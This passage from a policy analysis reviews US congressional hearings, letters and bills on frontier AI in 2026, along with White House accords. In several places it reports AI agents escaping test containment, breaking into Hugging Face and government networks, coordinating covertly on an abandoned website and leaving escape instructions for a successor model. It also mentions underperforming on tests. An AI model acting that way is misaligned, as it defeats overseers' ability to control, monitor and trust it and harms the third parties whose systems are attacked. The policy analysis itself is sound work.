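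Companies sometimes send witnesses other than their chief executives. The witnesses at a House cybersecurity hearing on June 4, 2026, included a vice president from Google's threat intelligence group and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Such witnesses may know more than a chief executive about how attacks work, but they are unlikely to have the authority to tell a member that the company would stop training its next model.

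## What the hearings produced

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting frontier AI development, more than three years after Altman suggested licensing to senators. The hearings led to a licensing framework and to written answers that added some detail, and they probably influenced several bills. But when members acted on frontier AI in 2026, they were mostly responding to AI agents breaking into computers and to warnings from people who build AI.

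A bill that follows a hearing may have other causes. The best evidence that the hearing led to the bill is what its sponsors said at the time and whether the dates fit.

### From a licence to a testing programme

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of September 2023 is the outcome most plausibly attributed to a hearing. The two senators had run the 2023 hearings, and within four months they adopted the witnesses' idea of a licensing agency.

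The detailed legislation that Blumenthal had hoped to see by the end of 2023 didn't appear. Two years later, he and Hawley proposed something different, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models. Companies that didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

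That minimum fine is small for a large company. Larkfield, the imaginary company with revenue of $10 billion a year, takes in about $27 million a day, so it could pay the fine with less than 4% of its revenue. A regulator would need to charge much more to deter a company in a close race, which the words "at least" allow.

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers couldn't deploy a system until it met the bill's safety criteria, which would make the bill close to a licensing regime. But the stated purpose of the programme in the text from the U.S. Congress is more modest, to give legislators the test results they need to regulate AI later.

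The bill also leaves the question of a permanent licence to the Energy Department, which would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that the options for dealing with superintelligence include nationalisation.

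Testing first is a sensible response to what the senators heard in 2023. Amodei told them the science of testing was at an early stage, and Altman couldn't give Kennedy a list of tests with pass marks. An agency that can't tell which models are dangerous would run a bad licensing system. But testing first would delay permanent oversight. If the bill had become law on September 29, 2025, the day it went to committee, testing would have started by the end of December and the plan for permanent oversight would have arrived in late September 2026, more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

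The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz. Almost a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

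The 2025 bill grew out of work that began with the hearings. It was already ten months old when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which gave its sponsors a new argument for it.

### Written questions and investigations

Questions for the record are the only result unique to hearings, and they were useful in 2023. Altman's written answers, for example, contained his idea of licensing models more capable than those already shown to be safe, which he hadn't explained in his oral testimony.

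The letters that members of Congress sent to OpenAI in 2026 all followed the Hugging Face break-in, and none depended on a hearing.

#### House Democrats, August 10

Casar and his colleagues wrote to the companies on the same day they asked Speaker Johnson for public hearings. Stanciuc reported that the letters to the companies contained 23 questions, with answers due by August 24. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI. In one question, the members asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

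OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in two days after that deadline. The report may have addressed some of the members' questions, but the company had other reasons to publish it, including pressure from customers and the press. It is unclear whether OpenAI also answered the questions individually.

#### Blumenthal and Hawley, September 9

The two senators wrote to Altman separately on the same day. Blumenthal asked seven questions and wanted answers by September 24. In the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026), he said researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, where the agents had been communicating for weeks. He asked:

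- how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts, and when it found out about them;
- for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised;
- whether it had withheld information from the outside investigators;
- why it had released GPT-6 Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor;
- whether the company had rejected any recommendations from its own Safety and Security Committee.

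The last question is particularly good because Toner told Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2024 that internal safeguards are fragile when money is at stake. A list of rejected recommendations would help show whether she was right about OpenAI.

Blumenthal also used the letter to promote the 2025 bill, saying the incident showed the need for mandatory independent audits like those the bill would require.

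Hawley's letter opened an investigation by the subcommittee he chaired. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that he asked 16 questions and gave Altman until October 1 to answer. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" because the company hadn't taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and he complained that it had redacted important details from its report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that he wanted detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions.

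Those documents would be more valuable than another set of polished answers. A message written during the break-in shows what managers knew at the time, which would help a court decide whether they had been reckless.

#### What OpenAI said

In a short public statement, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the break-in "an important moment for AI safety" and said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This was a weak reply to Hawley, who had written partly to complain about what that report left out.

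By early December, the press had not reported any written answer to Hawley's 16 questions. It is also unclear whether OpenAI answered Blumenthal's seven. Companies sometimes reply to such letters privately, so OpenAI may have responded. Either way, voters and other members of Congress learned little from the letters beyond the questions.

Hawley's investigation led to the hearing, which he held on September 30, the day before OpenAI's deadline to answer his letter. Unless the company replied early, senators had to question five outside witnesses without its answers. Hawley had asked Altman in the letter who is liable "when AI goes rogue," and the subcommittee spent much of the session on that question.

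That week, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. These agencies could do more with that information than a senator's staff, but Van Hollen had no more power than Blumenthal to compel an answer.

### The bills of 2026

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Many have nothing to do with limiting frontier models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list, includes bills against digital impersonation and fraudulent advertising. The main proposals that would restrict or supervise frontier developers, apart from the Sanders-Casar ban and the liability bills, were these:

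| Proposal | Sponsors | Limit it would set | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory federal testing | Senate bill, September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the government could order them to | House bill, July 2026 |
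| FRONTIER Act, original version | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits | House bill, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan | Evaluations, with government power to block dangerous models | Revised text by early December 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D), Brian Schatz (D) | Enforceable standards, and government access 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it, September 2026 |
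| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | A licence before release | Senate bill, December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R), Don Beyer (D) | Government safety standards, and possible bounds on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

#### Two bills on July 23

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. This is a reasonable check on a drastic power, but 700 agents can do a lot of damage during the time consultation takes.

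Russell asked senators for a compulsory kill switch in 2023, and Smith asked for a safety brake, three years before the idea appeared in this bill. Their testimony may have influenced the sponsors, though kill switches are an old idea and the sponsors could have found it in many other places.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, with four more sponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill is the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the pair had released seven weeks earlier. The break-in happened after that release, so it can't have inspired the draft.

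Anthropic's Mythos model seems a likelier cause of the recent policy activity than the hearings. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a remarkable change in Washington's attitude to AI from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Until then, the White House had mainly tried to override state safety laws. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in the same week that Trump signed an order on testing frontier models.

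The June draft would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year, and report incidents to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government would have licensed the auditors but would not have restricted what developers could build, so *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill.

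The draft would also have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws on how companies develop AI models. Bullock thought the rest of it was the best federal plan so far, but that this provision made the draft harmful overall. If a new danger had emerged in 2027, a state could have been unable to enforce its own rules on developers until 2029 or later.

Supporters of private auditing argued that a market of auditors could keep up with technology better than fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, made that case in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. The obvious risk is that developers will shop around for a lenient auditor. Freedman wanted to hold auditors accountable for real-world outcomes. That is the right principle, but if the harm is a rare catastrophe, an auditor can collect fees for many years before anyone discovers a mistake.

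#### The stronger bills of December

The December bills went much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from the June draft.

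Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so it comes closest to what Altman proposed in 2023. Trahan's revision is less strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. She was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not signed on to it.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into developing new models, and require meaningful human oversight of the work.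 In practice, it could ban fully automated AI research.

As with a licensing threshold, a limit on computing power would be easier to apply in advance than a limit on capabilities. If CAISI barred L-6 from scoring more than 20% better than L-5, Larkfield might not know it had broken the rule until it had finished training L-6. Capability limits also give a developer a reason to make its model do badly on the test.

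These provisions closely resemble the testimony at Hawley's hearing two months earlier. Hobbhahn had asked for embedded evaluators, Ohm for liability when agents attack strangers, and Kokotajlo for a cut in the computing power that companies use for AI research. The draft differs in some details. Hobbhahn, for example, wanted the evaluators to be independent researchers rather than government staff. But it is hard to find an earlier bill that combines all three ideas.

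The match doesn't prove that the hearing led to the outline, because the witnesses and their organisations had been promoting these ideas elsewhere, and the sponsors sit in the House, not the Senate. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Jacobs said companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Neither sponsor mentioned a hearing. Most likely, the incidents persuaded the sponsors to act, and witnesses and other experts supplied many of the remedies.

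Schiff gave similar reasons in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September. He cited warnings from AI experts and executives and the loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute also told the Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response.

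Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act built on the work of a task force of 24 House members from 20 committees, according to PYMNTS. The bill covers standards, research funding, workers and education, and none of its six priorities is a limit on frontier development.

### September in the Senate and House

For about a week in September, senators seemed close to introducing an AI safety bill. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted the bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

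If that was the draft from Cruz's committee, his position had changed considerably since he argued against regulation in May 2025. But the talks didn't produce a bill that month. Although the heads of the AI companies seemed to agree on regulation, Gold and Wu found no consensus in Congress.

On September 29, Warner tried to bypass the negotiations by asking the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. The bill's AI Safety Board would set enforceable standards. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

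Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota and Klobuchar. That bill was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues listed on December 4.

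Cruz's wish for independent judges is worth taking seriously, because a regulator that sets the standards, runs the tests and decides the penalties has a lot of power. A right of appeal to a court would address much of his concern without requiring senators to reject the whole bill.

House Speaker Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. Outside the White House on September 29, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and offered more deliberation, but did not offer legislation.

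### The White House acted first

The executive branch moved faster than Congress in 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Warner's proposed review would be compulsory and last 45 days.

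On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps to take. It also said that making these steps law might make sense "over time". When a reporter asked Trump why people should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

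Hawley's hearing was the next day, so the commitment can't have been a response to anything said there. The executives may have wanted to announce something before senators met, but the summer's break-ins and the public warnings that followed are enough to explain the commitment.

On October 9, the administration also began requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents, after one of Anthropic's models had entered government networks without permission. This account comes from AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated summary that should be checked against the official text. According to the summary, the administration hadn't explained how it would enforce the rule or what penalties companies would face. Even if the rule is enforceable, it applies after an incident has occurred and doesn't limit what companies may build.

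On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

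These commitments are more specific than most of what executives had told Congress under questioning. A deadline is easy to check, and a company that misses one will be expected to explain why. Outsiders can also check whether Larkfield has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has access to important information. Because the accord is nonbinding, Larkfield could still dismiss an auditor who objects to a profitable release.

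Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach to approving models. If so, frontier developers were already subject to something like a licence, but without published standards, a right of appeal or any assurance that the next president would continue it. That gives both supporters and opponents of licensing a good reason to want Congress to decide.

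### What became law

None of the federal proposals in this section had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. The House then left for the election. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues still described the strongest frontier bills as options under consideration.

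Even the less controversial work was unfinished. In June the House Science Committee took up a bill to establish CAISI in law, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, wanted more money for CAISI than members had proposed (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Most of the tougher bills would rely on CAISI or another part of the Commerce Department, so CAISI's budget matters almost as much as the bills' wording.

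States did more than Congress. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are binding and partly overlap with the June draft, but they mainly require companies to explain and report what they do, which is very different from requiring a pause or a licence.

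Congress failed to act for several fairly ordinary reasons. Republican leaders controlled the timetable and didn't think the matter was urgent. Trump wrote in September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Members who wanted a law disagreed about state laws and how much to trust the industry, and the House lost six weeks of its calendar to the election. Congress also has a long record of putting off technology bills. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group formed by Schumer recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it.

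### What is planned for 2027

All the bills described here will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a month after Schiff announced his bill. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce them. This matters little for the SAFE AI Act, because its sponsors had published only a draft and were still asking for comments.

The bill's bigger problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, just after the date by which Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of automated AI research. Members who take his forecast seriously should want the limits on automated research to start much sooner, even if the rest of the system takes longer to build.

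Democrats will control the committees from January. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee, where the 2025 evaluation bill has been pending. Hawley will lose the subcommittee that opened the OpenAI investigation, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue it. Democrats will also be able to seek subpoenas for the answers that Casar, Blumenthal and Van Hollen could only request in 2026. Passing a law will still be hard because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto power.

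Two proposals would give AI its own committee. Before the election, Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House, Solender reported. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. The House could create this one by itself.

The Center for American Progress wants a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, to deal with the danger of automated AI research. Its article, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argues that the threat is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. One committee could handle a subject now divided among Commerce, Judiciary, Homeland Security and several other committees, and its members would have time to learn the technical details. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and it would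 need explicit authority to write legislation and get a vote on it. Congress gave those powers to a joint select committee on the budget deficit in 2011, but its members failed to agree on a plan.
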